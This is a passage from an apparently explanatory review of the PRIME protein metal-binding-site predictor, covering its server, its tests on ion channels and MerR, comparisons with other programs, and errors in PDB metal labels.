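| PRIME, published version | 10.7 s | 2.5 days |
| BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, 50 orientations | 16.0 s | 3.7 days |
| Earlier structure-based programs | 70 to 137 s | 16 to 32 days |

The server times in this table are only illustrative, because Onoda Lab gives no exact averages. PrOMet's total is also uncertain, because it comes from a single structure. The 2.5-day figure for the published version of PRIME depends on 10.7 seconds covering every ion of interest. If it covers only one, a search for all 14 could take up to 35 days.

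Hokkaido University exaggerates when it says in its English release that PRIME can map metals in whole organisms "on a scale that was not practical before". Each protein is a separate calculation, so ten machines could finish the older programs' work in two to three days. Laveglia and colleagues had already run MoM2 on the complete human and *Escherichia coli* proteomes, and they report that it can process an entire proteome within a few hours on one workstation. For 20,000 proteins in five hours, that would be 0.9 seconds each.

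MoM2 predicts only zinc, however, and the fastest sequence-based programs do not give the ion's position. PRIME is fast and gives exact positions for 14 ions, including sodium and potassium. It also makes smaller surveys easy, such as Xu and Onoda's search of 1,000 protein families, since 1,000 proteins would take about three hours at 10.7 seconds each.

### Using the public server

Onoda Lab's server accepts a structure file in PDB, mmCIF or ENT format, with or without gzip compression. Users can instead enter a PDB ID, and the server will download the experimental structure. Users can also enter an accession number from UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences. The server then uses the AlphaFold model and notes in the result that the input was a model. Unlike MIB2, the server does not accept a sequence alone.

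After choosing a structure, the user selects one or more of the 14 ions. The server accepts one structure per submission, with a maximum file size of 64 MB and a maximum of 250,000 atoms. It also limits the amount of work, which it counts in chain–ion units. Searching one chain for one ion uses one unit, and a submission can use up to 500:

units = number of chains × number of ions

Searching a four-chain protein for all 14 ions uses 56 units, well within the limit. The largest assembly the server can search for all 14 has 35 chains, which uses 490 units. A 60-chain assembly, as in the shells of some viruses, would need 840 units for a full search. The user could still search it for up to eight ions at a time if it met the limits on file size and atom count.

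Few individual proteins will exceed these limits, but the server is unsuitable for a whole proteome because it accepts only one structure per submission. Onoda Lab advises people with larger jobs to run the software on their own computers. For medium-sized batches of zinc predictions, MoM2's server is more convenient because users can upload a list of PDB or UniProt IDs.

Each PRIME job has its own results page, which the user can bookmark. Onoda Lab deletes the results and any uploaded structure after a week. The lab describes submissions as private and does not list the results pages or let search engines index them. But the pages have no login, so anyone with the address can presumably open them. Researchers with confidential structures may prefer to run PRIME themselves.

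The server is free for academic and commercial use and requires no registration or email address. It sets no cookies and has no tracking software. The only outside service the page contacts is Google Fonts, and the user's browser stores the list of recent jobs.

Onoda Lab released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. The lab does not specify whether this licence also covers the trained weights, so a company might want to check before building PRIME into a product. The server's results are under a CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone can republish or adapt them, including commercially, if they credit the source. Users keep the rights to any structure they upload.

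## Ion channels, sites between chains and structures without the metal

Most of the sites described so far are easy to predict because one chain holds one metal ion and researchers measured the structure with the metal in place. Ion channels are harder because several chains may hold a row of ions only a few ångströms apart. Many other structures contain no metal, and the residues that would hold one may have moved apart. Hokkaido University presents two ion channels as successes for PRIME, while Onoda Lab warns users of the server about all of these difficulties.

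### The potassium channel KcsA

KcsA is a protein from the soil bacterium *Streptomyces lividans* that lets potassium ions cross the cell membrane. According to *Ion permeation in potassium ion channels* (Coates, 2020), KcsA was the first potassium channel with a known structure, and channels of this type favour potassium over sodium by about 1,000 to 1.

Four identical chains surround a central pore. In its narrowest part, the selectivity filter, each chain contributes five residues: threonine, valine, glycine, tyrosine and glycine. The residues' oxygens point into the pore and form four binding sites in a row. At each site, eight oxygens, two from each chain, surround the potassium ion and replace the water molecules that surround it in solution.

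In the potassium channel KcsA, most of the atoms that bind the metal are backbone oxygens, and none of the five residues at the site is a cysteine, histidine, aspartate or glutamate, so many older programs would not search there. A language model has an easier task, because potassium channels share this five-residue sequence. PRIME may also have trained on other potassium channels with nearly the same site, so KcsA may be an easier test than it looks.

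Hokkaido University says in its English release that PRIME accurately predicts "the 14 metal-binding sites" of a four-chain potassium channel. It does not name the channel, but this is presumably KcsA (PDB entry 1K4C), the example in its Japanese release.

The number 14 is hard to explain. The RCSB PDB page for 1K4C, *Potassium Channel KcsA-Fab complex in high concentration of K+*, lists one KcsA chain and seven potassium ions. To build the whole channel, software places four copies of the chain and its ions around a central axis. An ion on the axis remains a single ion, while an ion anywhere else becomes four. The four ions in the filter lie on the axis, so the whole channel has 7, 10, 13 or 16 ions, depending on where the other three are, and cannot have 14. PRIME may have predicted extra sites where the entry has no ion, or the count may include duplicates. Without an explanation, it is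 difficult to check whether PRIME predicted the sites "accurately".

### Why the merging distance matters

Coates gives the spacing between neighbouring sites in the filter as about 3.5 Å, only 0.5 Å more than the server's default merging distance. Suppose the four ions are at 0, 3.5, 7.0 and 10.5 Å along the pore, and PRIME predicts 0.3, 3.2, 7.1 and 10.3 Å. Every prediction is accurate to within 0.3 Å, but the first two are only 2.9 Å apart, so the server would merge them and return three sites.

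Onoda Lab therefore recommends a smaller distance for ion channels, such as 1.0 Å. Two neighbouring predictions would then merge only if their errors brought them 2.5 Å closer together.

The close spacing also makes it easy to score well. The midpoint between two neighbouring ions is 1.75 Å from each, so with a cutoff of 2 Å, any prediction on the line between them counts as correct. A program could appear accurate by finding the pore without locating the individual sites. A convincing test on KcsA would need a cutoff of about 1 Å and would also have to count the sites.

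It is also uncertain whether all four sites hold potassium at the same time. A crystal structure averages over many copies of the protein, and potassium and water look similar in the electron density map. Coates describes a 2003 experiment that replaced potassium with thallium, which is easier to detect, and led to an estimate of two potassium ions and two water molecules in the filter. Langan, Vandavasi and colleagues (2018), in *Anomalous X-ray diffraction studies of ion transport in K+ channels*, studied a different channel with the same filter sequence, using X-rays of a wavelength that makes potassium itself stand out. They found potassium at all four sites.

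The simulations in *A Multi-Scale Approach to Model K+ Permeation Through the KcsA Channel* started with potassium in all four sites of the filter. After warming from 60 to 300 K, only the two inner sites still held it in each of ten runs. PRIME predicts where an ion can sit, not how many sites are full at once, so four predicted sites would be compatible with any of these results.

### The human zinc-activated channel

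The second example is a human channel that opens when zinc binds to the part outside the cell. Hokkaido University reports in the Japanese release that PRIME found 9 of the channel's 10 zinc sites. The release does not name the structure, but the total of 10 matches RCSB PDB's *Structure of a Cys-loop Receptor in Zinc Binding State*, a cryo-electron microscopy structure with five identical chains and two zinc ions on each.

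Because the chains are identical, the 10 sites are two sites repeated five times. If this is the structure Xu and Onoda used, PRIME found one site in all five chains and the other in four. That is a good result, but it is weaker evidence of PRIME's general accuracy than finding 9 of 10 unrelated sites would be. The missed copy may be a borderline case, since PRIME-probe's scores can vary with orientation and each chain is oriented differently.

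There is also a dispute about where the zinc binds. In the structure with 10 ions, two aspartates and a histidine hold one zinc on each chain, and two histidines hold the other, all typical zinc-binding residues. In *Structural basis of human zinc-activated channel (ZAC) signaling and modulation*, Zhou, Long and colleagues (2026) determined new structures of the channel and found only five zinc ions, one at each boundary between neighbouring chains. Each ion binds mainly through the attraction between its positive charge and the electrons in the aromatic rings of a phenylalanine from one chain and a tyrosine from the next. An arginine and a glutamate also contribute.

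Zhou and colleagues tested this by changing the residues and measuring the current through the channel. Replacing either the phenylalanine or the tyrosine with alanine stopped the channel from responding to zinc. In an earlier study they cite, changing single residues of the aspartate–histidine site had little effect, although changing all three stopped the response. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the earlier results as a whole do not support an important role for either of the older sites in opening the channel.

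Zinc could still bind at those sites without opening the channel, so the 10 recorded ions could be correct, but PRIME's agreement with them is weak evidence for that. A program trained on known zinc sites would probably favour a cluster of histidines and aspartates, as might a researcher interpreting a blurred map. The site Zhou and colleagues found would be a much harder test, because it lies between two chains and has almost none of the usual residues. Neither release mentions testing PRIME on it.

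### Sites between chains

PRIME's server searches one chain at a time. Onoda Lab explains that when two chains hold a metal together, the program processes the site with half of the surrounding atoms missing. Such sites account for 4% of zinc ions, and PRIME's recall for them is 0.78 instead of 0.88.

These sites have little effect on the overall recall, which is 0.96 × 0.88 + 0.04 × 0.78, or 0.876. The figure of 0.78 is also uncertain, because it must come from few ions. Onoda Lab gives the number of chains (267) but not the number of ions. If there were 450 ions, only 18 would lie between chains, and PRIME would have found 14 of them. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.55 to 0.91, so the difference from 0.88 could be due to chance.

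PRIME finds a surprising number of half-complete sites. PRIME-seq probably helps, because a residue conserved for binding zinc is still recognizable when its partners are on another chain. Zinc's usual residues are also distinctive, and two cysteines pointing at the same empty spot may be enough for PRIME-probe to find the site.

This advantage may not extend to other metals. In KcsA, each chain supplies only two of the eight oxygens around each ion, so PRIME would be missing three quarters of the surroundings if it were given one chain. Every site in the filter lies between chains, and the proportion of such sites could be much higher for potassium than the 4% for zinc. Hokkaido University does not say whether Xu and Onoda gave PRIME one chain of KcsA or all four together. The server's help text seems to describe an option, available only for PDB IDs, to search the complete assembly, though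 a site on a repeated chain would then appear once for each copy.

Hokkaido University's Japanese release says that earlier programs that use only the structure predict sites between chains poorly. PRIME has a similar problem, and the release gives no scores to show that the older programs do worse. A program that uses only the structure need not have this limitation. If it considers every atom near a candidate point, it can treat a site between chains like any other, as long as the file contains both chains.

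PrOMet accepts complexes that include DNA, RNA and small molecules. Park and colleagues ran it on RuvAB, a ring-shaped bacterial motor protein. Some of its subunits carry magnesium and ATPγS, a stand-in for the cell's fuel ATP. Others carry ADP, the spent form of the fuel, and have no magnesium. PrOMet predicted magnesium only in the subunits with ATPγS. To make this distinction, a program needs information about the neighbouring molecule as well as the protein.

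### How a site changes without its metal

A metal pulls the residues around it into a fixed arrangement, and without it their side chains turn more freely. Cysteine's sulfur is bonded to the first carbon of the side chain, about 1.8 Å away, so a third of a turn of the side chain moves the sulfur almost 3 Å, which is more than the length of a zinc–sulfur bond. The site can therefore become hard to recognise even if the backbone does not move.

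In the zinc-activated channel, Zhou and colleagues found that the arginine's side chain moves to a new position when zinc binds, while the phenylalanine, tyrosine and glutamate stay nearly in place. Ciofalo and colleagues compared many zinc-free structures of the same zinc sites and found that when one residue was far from its usual position, the others often were too. In some structures of one four-cysteine site, the side chains were close together, while in others they pointed away from each other.

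The table compares the programs in the two zinc tests by Ciofalo and colleagues. The first test used 840 sites in 412 apo structures, and the second used AlphaFold models of 67 yeast proteins. For each apo structure, they took up to five predictions from each program.

| Program | Precision, apo structures | Recall, apo structures | Precision, AlphaFold models | Recall, AlphaFold models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
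| GASS | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| MoM | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Metal3D | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| BioMetAll | 0.15 | 0.18 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Metal1D | 0.15 | 0.15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| AlphaFold 3 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.71 | 0.68 |

No program found even half of the sites in the apo structures. MoM's high precision there is partly due to repeated predictions of the same site. Without credit for repeats, 372 of its 693 predictions were correct, or 54%.

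GASS and MoM found more sites than Metal3D because they compare the distances between backbone carbons and between the first carbons of the side chains, which move little when a side chain turns. Metal3D uses every atom, so it works well when the residues are in their metal-binding positions but badly otherwise. It made a prediction for only 239 of the 412 structures, mostly because its candidates in the others scored below the threshold. An empty result from Metal3D for an apo structure is therefore poor evidence that the protein binds no metal.

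These scores may slightly exaggerate the problem, because nearly half of the 840 sites belong to four groups of equivalent sites, and those groups also show the most side-chain movement.

PRIME probably falls somewhere between these programs. The sequence is the same with or without the metal, so PRIME-seq should still identify the right residues. But PRIME-probe relies on the three-dimensional surroundings, so displaced side chains could cause errors, as they do with Metal3D. Neither release includes a test on metal-free (apo) structures.

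### AlphaFold models as input

For a UniProt accession, the server uses an AlphaFold model. Onoda Lab describes this model as a single "apo-like" structure and warns that PRIME can miss a site that forms only when the metal binds. Ciofalo and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that AlphaFold tends to place side chains roughly where they would be with the metal present, even though it does not model the metal. This is plausible because AlphaFold learned from PDB structures, many of which contain metals.

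The two views are compatible, because AlphaFold may arrange a common zinc site correctly but miss one that requires a larger movement, and a single model cannot show both forms of a protein. Ciofalo and colleagues call their observation preliminary and note that zinc may be an especially favourable case.

The large improvement in their table is also partly due to the list of real sites. For the apo structures, the holo structures provided a complete list, but the list for the yeast proteins contains only the 62 sites that at least two programs found. A site that all four programs missed was not on the list, so it could not lower any program's recall. Ciofalo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the sites found by two programs are wrong, based on false-positive rates of 10% to 20% for each program. This assumes that the programs' errors are independent, but a misleading group of cysteines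 could cause the same error in several programs.

In a more direct comparison, Park and colleagues predicted the structures of 200 proteins with AlphaFold 3, without giving it any metals, and ran PrOMet and Metal3D on both the models and the crystal structures. PrOMet did only slightly worse on the models, while Metal3D's performance fell more sharply. PrOMet mostly failed where the side chains were more than 2 Å out of place and fewer than three atoms were still in position to hold the metal. When several atoms were still in position, it usually found the site despite some distortion.

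However, Park and colleagues kept only models with an average side-chain error of at most 3 Å around the metal, and they excluded sites between chains. The drop could be much larger for a protein with a poor model, or one that binds its metal together with another chain.

### Cryo-electron microscopy

Cryo-electron microscopy maps are often less sharp than those from crystals, so the atoms around a metal may be slightly misplaced. Park and colleagues found that PrOMet, Metal3D and BioMetAll did worse on structures built from these maps, by similar amounts. They also trained a version of PrOMet only on high-resolution structures to see whether the lower-resolution ones were useful.

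| PrOMet's training structures | Test structures | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All resolutions | X-ray | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.779 |
| All resolutions | Cryo-electron microscopy | 0.543 | 0.818 | 0.653 |
| High resolution only | X-ray | 0.807 | 0.695 | 0.747 |
| High resolution only | Cryo-electron microscopy | 0.547 | 0.736 | 0.627 |

With the full training data, PrOMet found slightly more of the recorded sites in cryo-electron microscopy structures than in crystal structures. Its F1 was lower on the cryo-electron microscopy structures because it predicted many more sites where no metal was recorded. Some of these may be real ions that researchers left out, since a metal is easy to mistake for water in a blurred map. Training only on high-resolution structures lowered recall for both types, so the lower-resolution structures were worth including.

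Hokkaido University says PRIME also works well on AlphaFold2 models and cryo-electron microscopy structures, but gives no scores for either. The first example it then gives, KcsA, does not support this claim, because 1K4C is an X-ray structure with the potassium in place. The zinc-activated channel is a better example, but if Xu and Onoda used the structure with 10 ions, its residues were already in position around the zinc.

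KcsA could provide a harder test because its filter changes shape at low potassium concentrations. The researchers who determined 1K4C also deposited a low-potassium structure, 1K4D. Running PRIME on both would show whether it still finds the sites after the filter has changed.

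## Telling one metal from another

The KcsA channel favours potassium over sodium by about 1,000 to 1, but many proteins are much less selective. According to *A metal-trap tests and refines blueprints to engineer cellular protein metalation*, metalloproteins typically bind at least one wrong metal more tightly than the one they need. The question of which metal binds at a site can therefore mean three things, often with different answers: which metals the site could hold, which one it holds most tightly, or which one it holds in a living cell.

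Hokkaido University claims that PRIME can predict selectivity, meaning which metal binds most tightly. But PRIME presumably learned about metals from PDB structures, in which researchers recorded whichever metal they believed was in the crystal.

### Binding strength and the cell's supply

For metal ions with a charge of 2+, binding strength usually follows the Irving–Williams series, which the chemists Irving and Williams described in 1948. From weakest to tightest, it runs

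magnesium < manganese < iron < cobalt < nickel < copper > zinc

Zinc binds less tightly than copper but far more tightly than magnesium. *Assessing Metal Ion Assignment Accuracy in Protein Data Bank Models* (Snell, Grime and colleagues, 2026) cites calculations that every protein site for a single magnesium ion would bind zinc orders of magnitude more tightly.

Proteins have trouble overriding this order because they are flexible. *Metal Preferences and Metallation* explains that a wrong metal can bind to only some of a site's residues or pull the residues into a different arrangement, which typically inactivates the protein.

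Cells get around the problem by controlling how much of each metal is available. They keep the tightest-binding metals scarcest. *Metalloproteome plasticity* gives typical concentrations in bacteria of about 10⁻³ moles per litre for free magnesium and 10⁻¹⁵ or less for free copper. If two metals compete for one site, then at equilibrium

(copies holding metal A) / (copies holding metal B) = (*K*ₐ × [A]) / (*K*ᵦ × [B])

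where *K* is how tightly each metal binds and the square brackets are its free concentration. Suppose a site binds copper a billion times as tightly as magnesium. At equal concentrations, copper would fill practically every copy. At the concentrations above, the ratio is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵ / 10⁻³, or 0.001, so about 1,000 copies hold magnesium for every one that holds copper.

The evidence for this pattern comes from bacterial proteins that sense metals. Each sensor switches genes on or off over the range in which its metal normally varies, so its sensitivity shows how much of the metal is usually available. *Protein metalation in biology* describes a study of seven such sensors from *Salmonella*, which together respond to manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, copper and zinc. Researchers measured how tightly each sensor binds its metal and its DNA, counted its copies in the cell and calculated the metal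 level at which it responds. These levels followed the Irving–Williams series in reverse.

The same site can therefore hold different metals in different places. *Promiscuity and preferences of metallothioneins* gives the example of MncA and CucA, two proteins from a cyanobacterium. They have similar folds and hold their metals with identical sets of residues, but MncA contains manganese and CucA contains copper. MncA traps its metal as it folds, so which metal it holds depends on what is available then.

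Researchers have also built calculators that estimate how metals compete for a protein in *Escherichia coli*, using the protein's measured affinities and the cell's metal supply. *Metalation calculators for E. coli strain JM109 (DE3)* provides separate versions for cells with oxygen, cells without oxygen and cells exposed to hydrogen peroxide. PRIME has no information about these conditions, so at best it can learn indirectly which metal a family of proteins usually contains.

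### A separate model for each metal

According to Hokkaido University, the binding sites of zinc, iron and copper differ only slightly, which makes these metals hard to tell apart. The university says PRIME captures each ion's binding pattern because Xu and Onoda trained a separate version for each ion.

Each version of PRIME estimates only whether its own ion binds. The process the university describes has no step for comparing ions, so PRIME could return zinc, copper and iron at the same point, all with high probability. This result is correct and useful if the site could hold any of the three. But a user who wants to know which metal binds most tightly has to compare probabilities that may not be on the same scale.

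One reason is that a network's probability depends on the mix of examples in its training data. In an ideal network,

odds of binding = strength of the evidence × (real sites / other probes in training)

Suppose the atoms around a probe are nine times as common at real zinc sites as at other probes, and also nine times as common at real mercury sites. The evidence for the two metals is then equally strong. If the zinc network trained on equal numbers of real sites and other probes, it gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. If the mercury network trained on nine other probes for every real site, it gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.50. Zinc looks much more likely, but only because its network's training data had a larger share of real sites.

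The zinc network's negative examples also matter. If none of them contain metal, the network can score well by recognising metal sites in general. To learn to tell zinc from copper, it needs copper sites among the negatives. Hokkaido University does not say whether Xu and Onoda included any.

Developers can calibrate scores to put them on a common scale. In *Interpretable prediction of zinc ion location in proteins with ZincSight*, Mechtinger, Axel and colleagues did this for their zinc predictor with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw scores into probabilities. Xu and Onoda could do the same for each ion, using one shared set of proteins, but they do not mention calibration in the release.

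A single network for all the ions can learn to compare them directly. PrOMet, the two-stage program by Park and colleagues, has a separate output that estimates the probability of each metal at a site. It predicts the most probable metal, but it picks only one even where several could bind.

No published test compares how well the two designs identify the metal. The closest is the AlphaFold 3 test by Park and colleagues, who ran the seven metals both together and separately.

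| AlphaFold 3's most confident prediction | All seven metals together | One metal at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Right site | 35% | 49% |
| Right site and right metal | 23% | 23% |

Counting every prediction, joint and separate runs each found the right site in 61% of the proteins, but separate runs put the right metal there more often (51% against 29%). That advantage disappeared when only the most confident prediction counted. When that prediction was in the right site, it had the right metal about two-thirds of the time in the joint runs and less than half the time in the separate ones. PRIME may do better, because its probabilities measure something different from AlphaFold 3's confidence scores. Still, the result shows that scores from separate runs can be a poor way to choose between metals.

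### Mercury and MerR

Hokkaido University offers only one protein, MerR, as evidence that PRIME can predict selectivity. Bacteria use MerR to detect mercury and switch on the genes that protect them from it. The university reports that PRIME predicted MerR's metal-binding site to be more selective for mercury than for zinc or cadmium, but it gives no scores.

This agrees with experiments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Structural Analysis of the Hg(II)-Regulatory Protein Tn501 MerR from Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found that the sulfurs of three cysteines hold the mercury in a flat triangle, each about 2.56 Å from it. Other chemicals that bind mercury strongly, including cyanide, could not remove it even in 100-fold excess.

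In earlier test-tube experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, activating MerR even partly took at least 100 to 1,000 times as much cadmium, zinc, silver or gold as mercury. In living cells, MerR does not respond to zinc, silver or gold, and responds only weakly to cadmium. Researchers have made mutants more sensitive to cadmium, but all remain selective for mercury.

Most of these experiments measured whether MerR switched genes on, not how tightly it binds each metal. A metal could bind without causing the change in the protein's shape that switches genes on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the geometry around the metal also explains the selectivity. In designed proteins with three cysteines, mercury sits in a flat triangle, while zinc and cadmium each also bind a water molecule and form a rough tetrahedron.

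Zinc, cadmium and mercury are in the same group of the periodic table, and MerR's relatives often fail to distinguish them. *Bacterial MerR family transcription regulators* describes these sensors as selective for an ion's charge but able to respond to different ions that have the same charge and the same arrangement of outer electrons. Ranking the three metals correctly could therefore be impressive, but there are several easier ways to get that result.

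One is chance. A program that ranked three metals at random would put mercury first a third of the time.

Another possibility is that the mercury network learned to give a high probability to any cluster of cysteines, because mercury binds sulfur extremely tightly. That simple rule works for MerR, but it would also rank mercury first at many zinc sites. Mercury might well bind more tightly than zinc at those sites too, but the proteins normally contain zinc.

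PRIME may also have trained on MerR itself or a close equivalent. The structure by Wang and colleagues has been public since 2016, and a structure of MerR from *Bacillus* was already available. The two proteins have almost no detectable sequence similarity but hold mercury in the same way. If Xu and Onoda separated their training and test proteins only by sequence identity, one could have been in the training set and the other in the test set.

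MerR holds its metal with three cysteines, two from one chain and the third from another. The public server searches one chain at a time, so it would process the site with a sulfur missing. Xu and Onoda do not say in the release whether they gave PRIME one chain or both.

A better test would include MerR's relatives ZntR, which senses zinc, and CadR, which senses cadmium. If PRIME's ranking changed to match each protein's measured preference, that would be good evidence that it can predict selectivity. If PRIME ranked mercury first for all three proteins, the test would show only that it can recognise cysteines.

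### Which metals programs confuse

Other programs have been tested on many more sites, and their mistakes follow a pattern. Mechtinger and colleagues built ZincSight from 42 zinc-site templates, then ran it on 1,183 sites for 11 kinds of metal ion. At a strict threshold, it found a high proportion of the sites for each transition metal (zinc, iron, copper, cobalt, nickel and manganese), but only some of the calcium and magnesium sites and none of the sodium or potassium sites.

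ZincSight also found 1,551 of the 1,588 zinc sites in a set of recent crystal structures, along with 117 false positives, of which 61 were copper sites and 16 were iron sites. Counting those 77 as correct would raise precision from 93% to about 98%, so ZincSight is better at finding transition metals than its zinc score suggests, but it sometimes mistakes other metals for zinc. The test probably understates this confusion, because every structure in it contained zinc and a general set of proteins would include more copper and iron sites.

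ZincSight had no examples of other metals to learn from, but PrOMet was trained on nine metals and still confuses some of them. Park and colleagues report that it often mistakes calcium and magnesium for each other, since they have the same charge and both bind mainly to oxygen. It also labels many manganese and iron sites as zinc. Copper was easier to identify even with few examples, probably because its sites are rich in histidine and cysteine and often have a distorted shape.

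PrOMet's F1 for identifying the metal was 0.74 overall, but 0.40 when each metal counted equally. The higher figure mostly reflects common metals such as zinc (0.86) and calcium (0.80). Any overall score for PRIME's ability to identify metals would also need to be compared with a score that counts each metal equally.

Park and colleagues attribute the bias towards zinc to its large share of the training data. They gave rare metals more weight to correct this, but removing the weights hardly changed the results. They conclude that the program needs more varied examples of the rare metals. Separate networks, as in PRIME, would not solve this, because the network for a rare metal also has few examples to learn from.

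In some of these errors, the program may have predicted the metal that binds most tightly instead of the one in the structure. This could be true when a program predicts zinc at a manganese site, because zinc usually binds more tightly than Mn²⁺ or Fe²⁺. PrOMet's data cannot be used to check this, because the labels record only the metal in each structure.

### How reliable the labels are

Park and colleagues checked how consistent these labels are by grouping training proteins that were at least 95% identical. In 473 of 4,166 groups, or 11%, the members carried different metals.

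The 11% is not an error rate, because it includes some differences that are not errors and can miss some errors. A site may hold different metals under different conditions, and two similar proteins may have metals at different sites. Errors go undetected in a group that has only one structure, or in which every structure has the same wrong label.

When the labels for a site conflict, no program can get them all right. If six structures of a protein have zinc at a site and four have manganese, a program that must choose one metal can be correct at most 60% of the time. PRIME has an advantage here because the site can be a positive example for both its zinc and manganese networks.

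Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Crystallographers identify a metal partly from its number of electrons, which differs very little between neighbouring elements. Manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, copper and zinc atoms have 25 to 30 electrons. A site that is only partly full also looks like one with a lighter metal.

Snell and colleagues measured the metals directly for 70 PDB entries. They used leftover protein, stored in freezers for years, from the same batches that the original researchers had crystallized. They fired protons at dried drops of each sample, which made each element give off X-rays at characteristic energies. For 42 of the samples, they repeated the measurement using X-rays instead of protons, and the two methods largely agreed.

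In 35 of the 70 entries, the recorded metal was inconsistent with the measurements. In another 32, the recorded metal was present along with others missing from the entry. Only 3 entries agreed with the measurements. In an earlier study of 30 proteins, some of the same researchers had found that the recorded metal was wrong in 17.

These figures don't mean that half the metals in the PDB are wrong. Snell and colleagues chose many of the proteins because their metal sites looked suspicious, and all 70 came from two large programmes that determined structures in bulk. The measurements also had important limits:

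- They could not detect sodium or magnesium. In 14 of the 35 inconsistent entries, these were the only metals in the original model, so the measurements could not have confirmed it even if it was right.
- They show what was in the protein before crystallization. In 31 of the 70 entries, the recorded metal could have come from the solution used to grow the crystals.
- They give the metals in the whole sample, not at each site, and do not distinguish bound metal from loose metal.

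The evidence is strongest where Snell and colleagues also put the measured metal into the structure and found that it fitted the original X-ray data better.

| Protein (PDB entry) | Metal originally recorded | Best explanation after re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Thiamin pyrophosphokinase family protein (3mel) | Magnesium | Iron at one site; other "magnesium" ions were sulfate or water |
| Methionine aminopeptidase (3mx6) | Manganese | Iron |
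| O-methyltransferase (4pcl) | Manganese | Nickel |
| Putative dioxygenase (4y0e) | Iron | Nickel, with the site only partly full |
| Superoxide dismutase (4yet) | Iron | About three-quarters iron and one-quarter manganese |

Superoxide dismutase has no single correct label, and even a corrected label for another protein may not match the metal that protein uses in a cell. Enzymes like the one in 3mel normally need magnesium, so the iron may have entered during production. The nickel in 4y0e probably came from the nickel-coated resin that the laboratory used to purify its proteins.

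Sequence similarity can also suggest the wrong metal. Researchers first classified a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium as an iron sensor because its sequence resembled those of known iron sensors. Direct measurement showed three zinc atoms per protein and no iron. PRIME-seq could make the same kind of mistake because it also relies on patterns that related sequences share.

To estimate how common suspicious sites are, Snell and colleagues compared about 160,000 metal sites in the PDB with their X-ray data. They scored each site by how far the number of electrons in the model differs from the data. More than 20,000 sites scored above 6, and more than 56,000 scored above 3. But the score is only a rough screening test. Among the re-measured proteins, a cutoff of 6 caught half of the inconsistent entries, and a cutoff of 3 also flagged all three consistent entries.

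Snell and colleagues warn that such errors will affect programs trained on the PDB. They probably have little effect on where PRIME places metals, since a site mislabelled as iron is usually still a metal site. They could affect its choice of metal much more, and ordinary tests would not reveal this. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a program scores higher for repeating the errors than for naming the metal that is really there.

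### What the August 2026 correction changed

On 24 August 2026, RCSB PDB, the US branch of the PDB, announced a correction of the archive's metal data in *Remediation of Metal-containing PDB Entries and CCDs*. CCDs are the archive's standard definitions of the small molecules and ions in its structures. The project did not re-examine which metal each structure contains.

The project's plan, wwPDB's *Metalloprotein Remediation*, covers about 900 definitions, 80 for single metal ions and about 820 for larger molecules containing metal, such as haem. It also covers about 13,000 entries that contain these larger molecules. According to the plan, "Entries containing only metal ions will not be impacted."

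The corrections deal with charges, bonds and standard shapes. For example, the old definition of one iron–sulfur cluster had badly distorted angles, which researchers could copy into new structures. The project also adds the coordination number and geometry of metals, and notes whether the geometry in an entry matches the standard definition. An unexpected geometry could be a sign that something is wrong with a site, but it does not identify the correct metal.

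The correction came about two weeks after PRIME's journal article appeared online, too late for PRIME to use. Retraining on the corrected archive would probably make little difference, because the correction doesn't relabel zinc or iron ions that are misidentified in ordinary entries. wwPDB says only that researchers may be able to submit evidence for a metal's identity with their structures in future.

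## Metal-binding proteins missing from the databases

A program can find unrecognised metalloproteins even if it predicts zinc where a protein binds iron, because the search only requires it to distinguish metal sites from the rest of the protein. Xu and Onoda used PRIME to search 1,000 families chosen at random from Pfam, a database that groups related proteins. In Hokkaido University's English release, Onoda calls the result "a large, almost hidden world of metalloproteins". Its size depends on how complete the existing records are and how many of PRIME's predictions are right.

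### How databases record metal binding

Pfam's curators start each family from a representative set of related sequences. Software lines these up position by position and turns the alignment into a profile hidden Markov model, a statistical description of which amino acids are likely at each position and where they tend to be missing or added. It then compares the model with a large collection of sequences, and every stretch that scores above the family's threshold becomes a member. *The Pfam protein families database* (Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024) reports that release 37.0 had 21,979 families, and that 76% of the 81 million sequences in the collection matched at least one. Many families cover only a domain, a part of the chain that folds on its own, so a long protein can belong to several.

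Curators describe a protein family's function from published research, but often no such research exists. Of 146 new families that Paysan-Lafosse and colleagues describe, 133 have no known function. One of them, DUF6994, may well bind a metal. The only evidence so far is that its structure, as predicted by AlphaFold, resembles a group of DNA-cutting enzymes that hold a metal ion in their active site, and that two residues that never vary within the family are suitably placed to bind one.

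UniProt records binding sites for individual proteins. Its reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, had about 568,000 entries in October 2022. Coudert, Gehant and colleagues (2022), in *Annotation of biologically relevant ligands in UniProtKB using ChEBI*, explain that curators take binding sites from papers and PDB structures, leave out molecules present only because of the experiment, and list the evidence for each site. For example, the entry for a yeast enzyme, L-lactate dehydrogenase, lists residue 146 as binding the iron of a haem group, with two papers and two structures as evidence. Automatic systems annotate the unreviewed section, TrEMBL, which had 229 million entries.

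Few metal-binding annotations come from direct tests of the protein. Aptekmann, Buongiorno and colleagues (2022), in *mebipred*, counted 94,720 Swiss-Prot proteins with a metal-binding annotation in February 2020, but experiments had verified the binding of only 4,251. Ugarte and Lawless (2024), in *Putative retina metal/metalloid-binding proteins*, report that about 17% of proteins in Swiss-Prot and 3% in TrEMBL have an annotated metal site, and conclude that many annotations are missing.

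If 17% of TrEMBL's proteins bound a metal, about 31 million would have no record of binding one. This estimate is probably too simple, because researchers choose which proteins to study, so Swiss-Prot is not a random sample of natural proteins. Aptekmann and colleagues point out that Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL also differ in how many near-copies they contain.

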